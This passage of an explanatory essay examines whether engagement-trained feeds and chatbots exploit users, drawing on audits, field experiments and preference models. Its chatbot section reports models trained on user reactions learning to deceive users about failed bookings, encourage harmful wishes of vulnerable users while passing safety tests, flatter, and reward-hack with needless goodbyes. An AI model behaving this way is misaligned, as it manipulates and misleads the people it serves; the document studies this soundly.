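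The researchers attribute this to people replying to posts that annoy them. One of them, Ziv Epstein, said that such reactions are fairly rare but strong, and that the algorithm learns from them and shows more posts like the ones that provoked them. The weights X published in 2023 show how this could happen. A predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like, and the formula did not distinguish friendly replies from furious ones.

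A post that clashes with a user's values may still be welcome, since some people enjoy an argument or want to know what their opponents think. Left-leaning users may also find more to disagree with on X. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that after the results came out the company changed its algorithm and cut recommendations of such "rage bait" by an order of magnitude. If so, the problem came from a setting that engineers could change without giving up ranking.

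### What happens when toxic posts disappear

The Twitter audit compared posts but didn't change what anyone saw. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues, 2022) tested whether unpleasant posts keep people on a service. *Essays on Economics of Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, describes the test in detail.

The researchers recruited 742 people, mostly through adverts on Twitter, to install a browser extension. For six weeks, it hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group of them. An algorithm scored each post and comment, and the extension hid those that at least three in ten human raters would probably call toxic, about 7% of what people would otherwise have seen. Because it hid them after the page had loaded, the platforms' algorithms received no signal of the change and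 continued to send equally toxic posts.

Without the toxic posts, people spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a fall of 9%, and 0.6 fewer minutes a day on YouTube, a fall of 7%. One might have expected them to stay longer, because raters had used a definition of "toxic" that includes being likely to make someone leave a discussion. Time on Twitter did not change significantly, though people opened it less often. People also saw 27% fewer adverts on Facebook.

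People spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other sites, mainly other social media such as Reddit, which nearly equals the drop in their time on Facebook and YouTube. What they wrote also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

These effects are modest, and the strength of the evidence depends somewhat on the statistical method. Under a more cautious calculation of uncertainty, the fall in an overall index of engagement was significant only at the 10% level. The fall in use can also be interpreted in two ways, as with the random feed on TipTop. People may have enjoyed the toxic posts and lost something when they disappeared, or the posts may have kept them on the service without making them better off.

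### Curiosity without enjoyment

A second experiment, with about 4,100 Americans, was designed to distinguish between these interpretations. Participants practised for a paid job transcribing social media posts. One of the practice posts was shown in either a toxic or a milder version. In one pair of versions, the writer said they hated either a racial group or Mondays. In the other, the writer either swore and called someone a moron or called them "very misguided".

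The researchers recorded whether people clicked to see the comments under the post, which took time and earned them nothing. They then asked each person how much pay they would want to transcribe 100 more posts. The lowest bidder would get the job at the second-lowest bid, so people had good reason to bid the lowest amount they would accept.

| | Hateful post | Profane post |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share opening the comments | +9.4 percentage points | +2.8 points (not significant) |
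| Change in pay requested | +$0.62 | No clear change |
| Entertainment rating out of 100, toxic version | 23.9 | 38.9 |
| Entertainment rating out of 100, milder version | 35.2 | 33.8 |

People asked for slightly more money to read more hateful posts, which suggests that they didn't open the comments because they enjoyed such posts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues conclude that toxic posts arouse curiosity, and that use can rise without users being better off. Someone may dislike a toxic post and still be unable to resist finding out how others responded.

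The evidence on pay is weaker than the evidence on clicks. The extra 62 cents, on an average bid of about $13.60, was no longer significant when the researchers left out the pilot study or included only people who had passed every comprehension check. They also inferred curiosity from behaviour rather than measuring it directly. Even so, the hateful post comes close to meeting the definition of exploitation, because it predictably draws people's attention even though they don't appear to value it. But the researchers chose the posts, so no recommender learned to use this effect.

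### Rankings designed to do good

If unpleasant posts make people use a platform more, promoting better posts might reduce use. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five redesigned rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. A browser extension altered the desktop feeds of all 9,386 participants except those in a control group. Two rankings promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of them also demoted insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model judged valuable to both Republicans and Democrats. A fourth selected posts that defied party stereotypes, and a fifth added news from credible sources.

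Across all five, the gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other one narrowed by an average of 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Time on Facebook fell by about 22 seconds a day and time on Reddit by 12 seconds, but time on X rose by 19 seconds. Outsiders had made X's feed both slightly less divisive and slightly more used. At least on desktop computers, then, X evidently had not tuned its feed to hold people for as long as possible, although platforms are often assumed to have done so.

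Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.038 standard deviations), and their well-being did not change. The added news and the stereotype-defying posts accounted for most of the decline. Both brought in posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow, and news can be gloomy. The ranking that promoted compassionate posts and demoted outrage reduced hostility between the parties without a significant decline in reported experience.

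A feed can therefore get worse by its users' standards even if it improves by a researcher's. The charge of exploitation concerns what users would endorse. Evidence that a ranking divides society supports a separate, serious criticism.

### Can platforms ask people instead?

Platform executives have acknowledged that engagement can be a poor measure of what people want. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that as posts approach the limit of what Facebook allows, people engage with them more "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". According to Social Media Today, Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, warned that ranking can surface the "car crash we can't look away from".

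The industry replies that companies don't rank by engagement alone. In Lawfare, people who have worked at and studied large platforms argue that a company that wants to last must also consider the health of its service, and that its recommenders use many kinds of signal.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence collected at a workshop with staff from seven platforms. Five of the platforms already used surveys about individual posts. A platform asks a small random sample of users whether, say, a post was worth their time. It then trains a model on the answers to predict what everyone else would have said about every other post, and adds the prediction to the ranking formula.

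Suppose a health-scare clip scores 0.9 for predicted engagement and 0.2 for "worth your time", and a cooking clip scores 0.7 and 0.6. If the survey score has weight w, the cooking clip ranks higher only when w is above 0.5, because 0.7 + 0.6w must be more than 0.9 + 0.2w. A company can truthfully say that it uses surveys and still set w so low that the survey scores rarely change what Mara sees.

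The predictions are also rough. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in the answers. Still, when Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test. Surveys may be uncommon outside the largest companies, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute describes their use in recommendation as "far from pervasive".

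Surveys about the whole service are harder for a ranking system to learn from, because most ranking changes affect overall satisfaction too little for a company to detect. Facebook's switch to "meaningful social interactions", one of the largest changes it has made, raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5% in one test.

Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by surveys about individual posts increases retention. Meta has since published some in *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a survey question about whether people intend to come back to the platform for similar content. The answers predicted next-day retention, and a ranking that used them improved retention, engagement and content quality in live tests.

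An intention is closer to a considered judgement than a click is. But Meta values the question mainly because it predicts return visits, and people can expect to return to something they wish they used less. In the *Digital Addiction* experiment, people predicted their future use quite well even though many of them wanted to cut it. A platform could ask whether people were glad they spent the time, but if it kept only the questions that predicted retention, it would still be optimising for retention.

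### Better content can cost use at first

The best evidence for the industry's reply comes from long-running tests. Cunningham and colleagues describe one in which YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a comparison group.

In one experiment, Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer penalties for low-quality posts, mainly clickbait and pages built to carry adverts. After a month these users were more active, seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

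YouTube had seen something similar in 2012, when it stopped maximising clicks alone and began to count watch time as well. Clicks dropped at first, but retention rose in the long run.

These results support Adam Mosseri's argument that a company eventually loses by giving people things they regret. They also show that a company could easily miss this, because experiments to decide whether to launch a feature typically last one or two weeks. A standard test would have counted against YouTube's change and in favour of Facebook's worse feed. An RL system with a short horizon would make the same mistake, while one with a horizon of months might avoid it if it could detect such a weak signal.

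The figures come from the companies' own accounts and from leaked documents, and companies have more reason to publicise a sacrifice that benefited them than one that didn't. The examples also concern clickbait and junk, which disappoint people fairly quickly. A feed of good clips that kept Mara up until one in the morning might never drive her away.

### Why people come back

Cunningham and colleagues define retention as a measure of "the active choice to use the platform", such as the number of daily users or sessions. Some visits are hardly active choices. Suppose Mara opens an app once every evening and enjoys it, while her brother opens it ten times a day when his phone buzzes and regrets most of the visits. Each counts as one daily user, but by number of sessions, he appears to value the app ten times as much as she does. A reward for quick returns, like Kuaishou's, has the same flaw.

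In the long tests at YouTube and Facebook, retention eventually responded to quality, so it isn't all habit. But some habit would help explain the delay, since people with a strong habit may keep opening an app for some time after it gets worse. The delay could also arise because people need time to notice a small change.

Engineers often treat retention as satisfaction by definition. *PrefRec* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes an RL recommender, developed with Kuaishou, that learns from "human preferences". A "teacher", either a person or a computer program, compares two records of user behaviour. In the paper's example, one user visits more and more often and the other less and less, and the teacher prefers the first record on the assumption that rising use indicates satisfaction.

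The system then learns a reward for each recommendation that reproduces the teacher's choices. If the rewards in the two records add up to R₁ and R₂, the model's probability that the teacher prefers the first is

exp(R₁) ÷ (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

With totals of 2 and 1, this is about 73%. The recommender is then trained to maximize the learned reward. That reward is based on the teacher's preferences, and users are not asked for theirs. If the first user's visits were rising because of a habit she wanted to break, the system would learn to encourage the habit.

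### Do people just give respectable answers?

A defender of ranking by engagement can reply that clicks show what people want more accurately than surveys do. People may click on quarrels but say in a survey that they want thoughtful posts, because that sounds better than admitting they enjoy quarrels.

However, the answers people gave in these studies were not especially flattering to them. Participants in the Twitter audit still asked for posts that attacked the other political side, and overall they slightly preferred the posts that the engagement ranking had picked. In the transcription experiment, people rated a foul-mouthed insult as more entertaining than a polite one. The bids for the job are even harder to dismiss, because anyone who asked for extra pay to seem high-minded risked losing the work. The bids are only weak evidence that people dislike hateful posts, and no evidence that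 people secretly enjoy them.

The objection is stronger against the surveys that companies run. Staff at several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" often get quite different answers. Companies also test wordings until one agrees with their existing measures of quality, so a survey may partly reflect the result the company wanted. People also tend to rate generously, with most answers on a five-point scale being fours and fives, which is why YouTube once offered options running up to "absolutely outstanding".

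Behaviour also depends on how a choice is presented. An internal Meta document from 2021 reported that 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch on the setting themselves, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. The gap is an effect of the default, so the first figure doesn't show that almost everybody wants to see like counts.

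## What do chatbots learn when they are trained on users' reactions?

Researchers can see what a chatbot learns from its users more directly than what a feed learns. A feed shows Mara videos that other people made, so any tactic it has learned lies in the pattern of its choices across hundreds of clips. A chatbot writes its own replies, so researchers can give a model the same message before and after training and read how the reply has changed.

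Companies have long trained chatbots by reinforcement learning on the judgements of paid raters. Some now also train them on the reactions of ordinary users, which cost nothing to collect. Some reactions, such as a thumbs-up or a heart, signal approval of a particular reply. Others, such as a long conversation or a visit the next day, show only that people are using the chatbot. Rewarding approval can reduce use, and vice versa, since people may most like a reply that lets them finish and leave the app.

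### Training on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a language model learns when some users approve of bad replies. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot to write more like it had in the top-rated sixteenth and less like it had in the bottom sixteenth, then repeated the cycle with the new version.

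| Setting | What raised the ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs or stealing | Encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
| Bookings | Not hearing that the booking system had failed | Claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on trying something risky | Taking the risk, which always turned out well | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took it |
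| Politics | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a simulated pharmacist with a gambling habit said she was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot praised the plan and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in similar ways.

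No real people took part in the experiment. The researchers wrote the users' weaknesses into the simulation, as other researchers had done with simulated feeds. They acknowledge that some of the settings were unrealistic, since real booking systems don't fail every time and risky choices don't always end well. The experiment is good evidence about what training does when users reward harmful replies, but it can't show how many real users would reward them.

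### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

Few people would give a high rating to a therapist who recommends drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, most of whom preferred sound advice. The chatbot received notes on each user, which described the vulnerable ones as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

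Some invented ratings show why such a small group can matter. Suppose the 2% of users who are vulnerable rate a harmful reply 9 and a sound one 5, while the other 98% rate them 2 and 7. A chatbot that treated everyone alike would do far better with sound replies, which average 6.96, than with harmful ones, which average 2.14. But if it can tell the two groups apart, it can average 7.04 by giving harmful replies to the vulnerable users and sound ones to everyone else. That is only about 1% higher, so a company that watched the average would have little reason to look for a problem.

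The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour even faster in a variation where the notes, instead of mentioning gullibility, said that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. In another variation, half the users were vulnerable and nothing distinguished them at the start, so the chatbot could only identify them from what they wrote during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and in 20% of those with the others.

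The chatbots learned this harmful behaviour in conversations of one or two turns, so it did not require much planning. When the researchers included rewards from up to ten steps ahead, training became unstable and the harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They still expect better long-range training methods to make manipulation more effective.

The researchers also asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before it replied. In one case, the reasoning for recommending methamphetamine included the need to "validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy". This may not show that the chatbot was planning to bring the user back, because the researchers' instructions had repeatedly pressed it to explain its motives, and such written reasoning may not reflect what produces the reply. The ratings had also never rewarded return visits.

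### How well did the remedies work?

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training. Even at as much as 75% of the data, these examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but they improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests, so it looked safer than it was. These tests were already a poor guide because they measure flattery and toxic language in general. The chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same on them as the original model.

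The second remedy was to have another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming false success, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often failed to remove these conversations, even though its input included the failed booking and it was instructed to treat hiding an error as deception.

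In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

Paid raters might also reward bad replies, but a chatbot usually has no information about the rater who will score it, so it can learn only what works on raters in general. A chatbot trained on users' reactions can use each user's messages and history to treat people differently.

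### Chai rewarded longer conversations

The earliest detailed report on real users comes from Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to invented friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained a small model to predict whether a reply would keep the user talking. The chatbot drafted four replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest score. This method used a learned reward but was not RL, because the chatbot itself never changed. The engineers called it a first step towards RL.

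The table compares several rewards, each tried on live users, with a baseline in which the same chatbot sent its first draft. One reward predicted whether the user would keep talking. Another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing a button to get a different one.

| What the reward predicted | Conversation length | Users still active after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The user carries on | +23.6% | +12.1% |
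| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding chatbots when users carried on the conversation lengthened conversations the most but improved retention the least. Rewarding acceptance, which is closer to approval, brought more people back but barely lengthened their conversations. This fits Adam Mosseri's argument that a service does better in the long run by giving people replies, or videos, they don't regret. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the exact ranking is less certain than the overall gain.

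These effects are much larger than the fractions of a percent that Kuaishou reports, probably because Chai was improving a weak chatbot that nobody had tuned for years. The engineers assumed that people talk longer because they enjoy it, and did not test whether any users wished they had stopped sooner.

In 2023 the press reported that a man had died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot on Chai's app. Williams and colleagues think the chatbot's published messages resemble those in their simulations and could have resulted from training for engagement. This is a conjecture about one case, and they had no access to the system involved.

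### Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner test. Users of Meta's chatbot can add a heart, or "love" reaction, to a reply, and do so about once per 1,000 messages. The researchers trained a model to predict these hearts and used its predictions as one of three rewards in RL, alongside helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight predicted hearts received.

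| | No weight | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from live users | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | Baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million live messages. Because everything else stayed the same, the added reward must have caused the differences, which is more than any published experiment on a feed can establish about RL. Safety scores also fell. The increase in hearts was small in absolute terms, from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages.

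The chatbot's replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The chatbot also learned to say goodbye. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to earn one. In some conversations, the version trained with the most weight on hearts said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had given no sign of leaving.

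This is reward hacking, in which a system raises its score by producing something that tends to accompany what its designers want, rather than the thing itself. The misplaced goodbye reveals little about human psychology, but the warmer tone comes closer to exploiting it, because people plausibly respond to warmth whether or not the answer is good. Han and colleagues found that their model for predicting heart reactions was poor at telling true replies from false ones.

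The goodbyes also show that approval differs from time spent. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and tended to close conversations. A reward for conversation length would have discouraged both behaviors. Meta nevertheless chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention among users. People whose share of hearts on their first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of using the chatbot in their second week. However, the team did not report whether training on hearts made anyone return.

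### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in April 2025 and began to withdraw within days. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them regardless of merit. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

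OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The GPT-4o update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". The company wrote that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and so probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on "short-term feedback".

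The update also added newer data and changed how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Meta's experiment isolated the effect of hearts, but OpenAI did not publish a similar comparison for the thumbs data. The episode is therefore better evidence of how a company can miss the result than of what caused it.

OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy that could block a release. It released the update because the users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

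*The New York Times* gave a somewhat different account after interviewing more than 40 current and former employees. In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, it reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns but lost the argument when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. If so, measures of use helped get the model released, even if it had learned to flatter from measures of approval.

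According to The Decoder, the newspaper also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of them died. Reports like these can't establish how common such crises are, or whether training on users' reactions contributed to them.

Some people remained attached to GPT-4o long after OpenAI removed the faulty update. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026, only 0.1% of users still used it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. Some of them protested, partly because they found its replacement cold. They had presumably heard the criticism of GPT-4o's flattery by then, but they still wanted to keep the model.

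### Do people prefer flattering answers?

Models from different companies flatter users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. One of the models was a version of GPT-4o from before the faulty update, so thumbs-up data can't be the whole explanation. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how much flattery comes from RL of any kind and how much from the text on which models first train.

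In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. The version of their paper published in *Science* in 2026 covers three experiments with 2,405 people.

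The comparison exaggerates the appeal of flattery, because the researchers had told the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable, and people may have been avoiding being scolded. Participants were also as likely to call the flattering chatbot objective or fair as the critical one. This matters more for the charge of exploitation, because someone who mistakes flattery for an impartial opinion isn't giving informed approval.

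Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, made a fairer comparison by including a neutral chatbot. In one of their experiments, 500 people tried unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

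In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, those assigned to a flattering chatbot became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those given a neutral chatbot, though they spent no less time with others. The difference in satisfaction is small, but it arose from one conversation every other day, and some people talk to chatbots far more than that.

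More flattery doesn't always win more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), about 400 people either discussed policy questions or worked on emails with one of four versions of the same model. People found the version instructed to put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But the two versions instructed to flatter scored no higher than the ordinary model, which already agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on one test.

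If that holds more widely, a company that rewards approval would have trouble removing the flattery its model already has but might gain little by adding more. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so Naveed and Fain could easily have missed a modest preference for extra flattery. They also found no significant difference in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of the finished emails.

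### What developers say they reward now

In August 2025, OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It also said it had changed how it uses feedback, was working on measures of long-term usefulness, and had started to suggest breaks during long sessions.

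OpenAI also said that it tracks whether people return each day, week or month, which it treats as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Kuaishou's engineers make the same assumption about their feed. The experiments on flattery give reason to doubt it, because people said they were more likely to return to the chatbot that made them less willing to apologise. Dropping time spent as a target removes the incentive to prolong conversations, but a target for return visits can still favour flattery.

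Researchers can also measure flattery directly. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its chatbot Claude was sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Users can rarely check the answers on these subjects, so a thumbs-up is weak evidence that the advice was sound.

### What carries over to feeds

A feed can only choose among items that already exist, so it can't tell Mara that her plan is brilliant or that a failed booking went through. But Chai's system considerably raised conversation length and retention just by picking one of four drafts, without changing the chatbot. A recommender picks from thousands or millions of items, which will include videos that flatter almost any belief. Creators also notice what the ranking favours and make more of it.

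What a system learns also depends on the kind of reward. Meta's chatbot learned to wrap up conversations because people leave heart reactions at the end. Most feeds learn from watch time and return visits, which don't similarly reward ending a session. Flattery may also work differently in a feed, because a video that agrees with a viewer is addressed to everyone, whereas a chatbot answers each user personally. X's ranking favoured posts that clashed with users' values because users replied to those posts.

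The finding most relevant to feeds is that a system can learn to treat a small group differently without planning ahead. Recommenders already hold long, detailed records of each user's behaviour. If a feed served 2% of its users badly in a way that raised their watch time, the average in an A/B test might barely change. Williams and colleagues found the problem because they knew which simulated users were vulnerable and had a language model score the replies to those users separately. An auditor of a real feed would seldom know which users were vulnerable. The auditor could instead give the feed two nearly identical viewing histories and compare the results, but a difference would not be suspicious in itself, because personalisation is supposed to produce one.

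## How can exploitation be told apart from serving a preference?

Two hypothetical users, Mara and Theo, each watch 90 minutes of short videos a night. They open the app at the same time, watch the same clips for equally long and like the same ones. Theo looks forward to his 90 minutes and would choose them again the next morning. Mara would have chosen 30 minutes if asked at breakfast.

A recommender trained only on logs has to treat Theo and Mara identically, because its predictions depend on their records and those records match. A larger model would make the same mistake. Logs from other users don't help, because those users are also an unknown mixture of people like Theo and people like Mara.

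Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They treat behaviour as the product of a person's hidden wants and a hidden "planner" that turns those wants into actions, well or badly. Any set of wants fits any behaviour if the planner is unknown. Theo might want to do exactly what he does, he might want nothing and act by reflex, or he might want the opposite of everything he does and get it wrong every time.

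Watching him in more situations doesn't rule out any of these explanations. Choosing the simplest one doesn't either, because the absurd ones take less code to write down than a realistic account of human biases. An observer therefore has to assume something about what people want or how they err that behaviour alone can't establish. A company that treats watch time as preference already assumes that people mostly do what they want.

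### A user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, start from a different assumption. Their user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If a clip appeals to the impulsive self, the user watches the next one automatically. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, and correctly forecasts how the impulsive self will behave. The model has four parameters:

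- p, or "moreishness", is the chance that a clip triggers the impulsive self.
- q, or "span", is the chance after each clip that the reflective self still wants more.
- v is the average value of a clip to the reflective self while that interest lasts.
- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing.

The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) clips on average, and the impulsive self then adds p/(1 − p). For someone who opens the app, the averages are:

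session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose each clip lasts a minute, v is 4 and W is 1. Theo wants 90 clips and watches 90, which gives a welfare of 3 × 90 = 270. Mara wants 30 but watches those plus 60 more, which gives a welfare of 3 × 30 − 60 = 30.

With enough sessions, a platform might notice that Theo's vary more in length than Mara's. But some users don't differ even in this way. Suppose a third user, Ana, has Mara's values of p and q swapped. She wants 61 clips and watches 29 more. Her session lengths have exactly the same distribution as Mara's, but her welfare is 154, about five times as high.

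Suppose engineers make Mara's feed more moreish and change nothing else. Her sessions lengthen from 90 minutes towards 120, and each added clip lowers her welfare by 1. At 120 minutes her welfare reaches zero, and beyond that she stops opening the app. Engagement climbs steadily and then collapses, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". Adam Mosseri argues that people leave a service they regret. In the model they do, but only after the added clips have cancelled out everything they gained from the feed.

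Engagement and welfare rise together when the platform finds clips that are more valuable or that hold the reflective self's interest for longer. Some moreishness can also be worth having. If making clips fully moreish also added 1 to the value of each, Mara's best feed would have a p of about 0.82, even though she would then watch four or five unwanted clips a night.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging feed can be worse for the user than the best available one in only two ways. It can be more moreish, or it can hold interest for longer with less valuable content, like a long series of tutorials when one short video would have been enough. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement is close to ideal. The platform in this model wants its users to be happy, so the harm doesn't depend on a conflict between profit and welfare.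 But the model leaves out changes in taste and assumes that people's reflective preferences are their true ones.

### Data that would separate Mara from Theo

The simplest extra information to collect is a user's answer at breakfast to "How long do you want to watch tonight?" The gap between that answer and how long they actually watch gives an estimate of p. But the gap would be a poor target to optimize, because a person who never opens the app has no gap.

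Ratings after a session also help. In the model, Ana's average satisfaction keeps rising with session length, while Mara's eventually falls. A small survey could therefore distinguish two groups whose viewing records are statistically identical.

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023), which the same researchers wrote with the economist Jens Ludwig, makes a broader case for this approach. It argues that algorithms should infer mental states and not just predict behaviour. The paper imagines a "smart" pantry that learns what its owner eats. She buys only small bags of Doritos because she can't resist them, and the pantry gradually replaces them with large ones. More data would help it predict what she will eat, but not find out what she wants to eat. The paper compares behavioural data to sonar, where an echo reveals a distance only to someone who knows how sound travels through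 water.

One suggested test is to compare quick, automatic actions, such as clicking on an article, with slower ones, such as reading it to the end. When the two differ, clicks are a poor guide to what users prefer. Consistent with this, Facebook's feed was biased towards friends of the user's own race or religion, but its friend suggestions, which people consider more deliberately, were not. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

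Search engines already make one correction of this kind. People click on whatever is at the top of the page, and engineers used eye-tracking studies to adjust for that bias. For feeds, however, *The Inversion Problem* says the necessary science has yet to be developed. The paper reports no known formal method that combines psychology and machine learning in this way, and it concedes that nobody can hope to measure true preferences.

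### When users don't know what the platform knows

Mara can forecast her own evening, so she doesn't lack information, but other users may. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that offers products of high or low quality. A user of a low-quality product eventually gets bad news about it, but not while the product is "glossy", meaning it looks better than it is. The paper's examples include mobile games with sophisticated graphics and easy early wins. Until bad news arrives, the user grows more confident in the product and will pay more for it.

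From data on similar people, the platform learns which products start out glossy. The user doesn't realise that it knows this. What happens next depends on how fast the gloss fades:

- If it fades quickly, disappointment is close, so the platform does better by steering people to good products. Users gain from its data.
- If it lasts, the platform does better by steering people to glossy products. Users lose.

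The platform's profit rises in both cases, so profit doesn't distinguish them. When gloss lasts and the catalogue is already large enough, adding products makes users worse off, because the platform is more likely to have something glossy to offer. A video service with millions of clips would have many glossy ones. Acemoglu and colleagues' theory covers products with prices, and they present no evidence from feeds. Still, clickbait looks like an example of short-lived gloss, and a convincing health myth looks like an example of lasting gloss.

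The manipulation also depends on the user's ignorance. If she understood what the platform knew, she could treat any offer other than her top-rated product as a warning, and the platform would lose its advantage. The definition of exploitation covers both glossy products, which exploit a lack of information, and moreish clips, which exploit a failure to act on reflection.

### Five tests and their weaknesses

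**Endorsement on reflection.** A researcher could ask Mara the next morning, or after a month away from the app, whether she is glad of the time she spent. This test is close to the definition, but the feed may have changed her preferences by the time she answers. In an example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a woman asks an AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries satisfies her more than holding her to the diet. She ends up sincerely content with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

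**Demand for advance limits.** Asking beforehand avoids that problem, and paying for a limit is stronger evidence of wanting one than just saying so. The estimate that 31% of social media use comes from self-control problems is based on choices of this kind. But it isn't obvious why the earlier preference should override the later one. The same paper adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. In a more ordinary case, someone who sets a 30-minute limit on Monday doesn't know how good Tuesday's videos will be.

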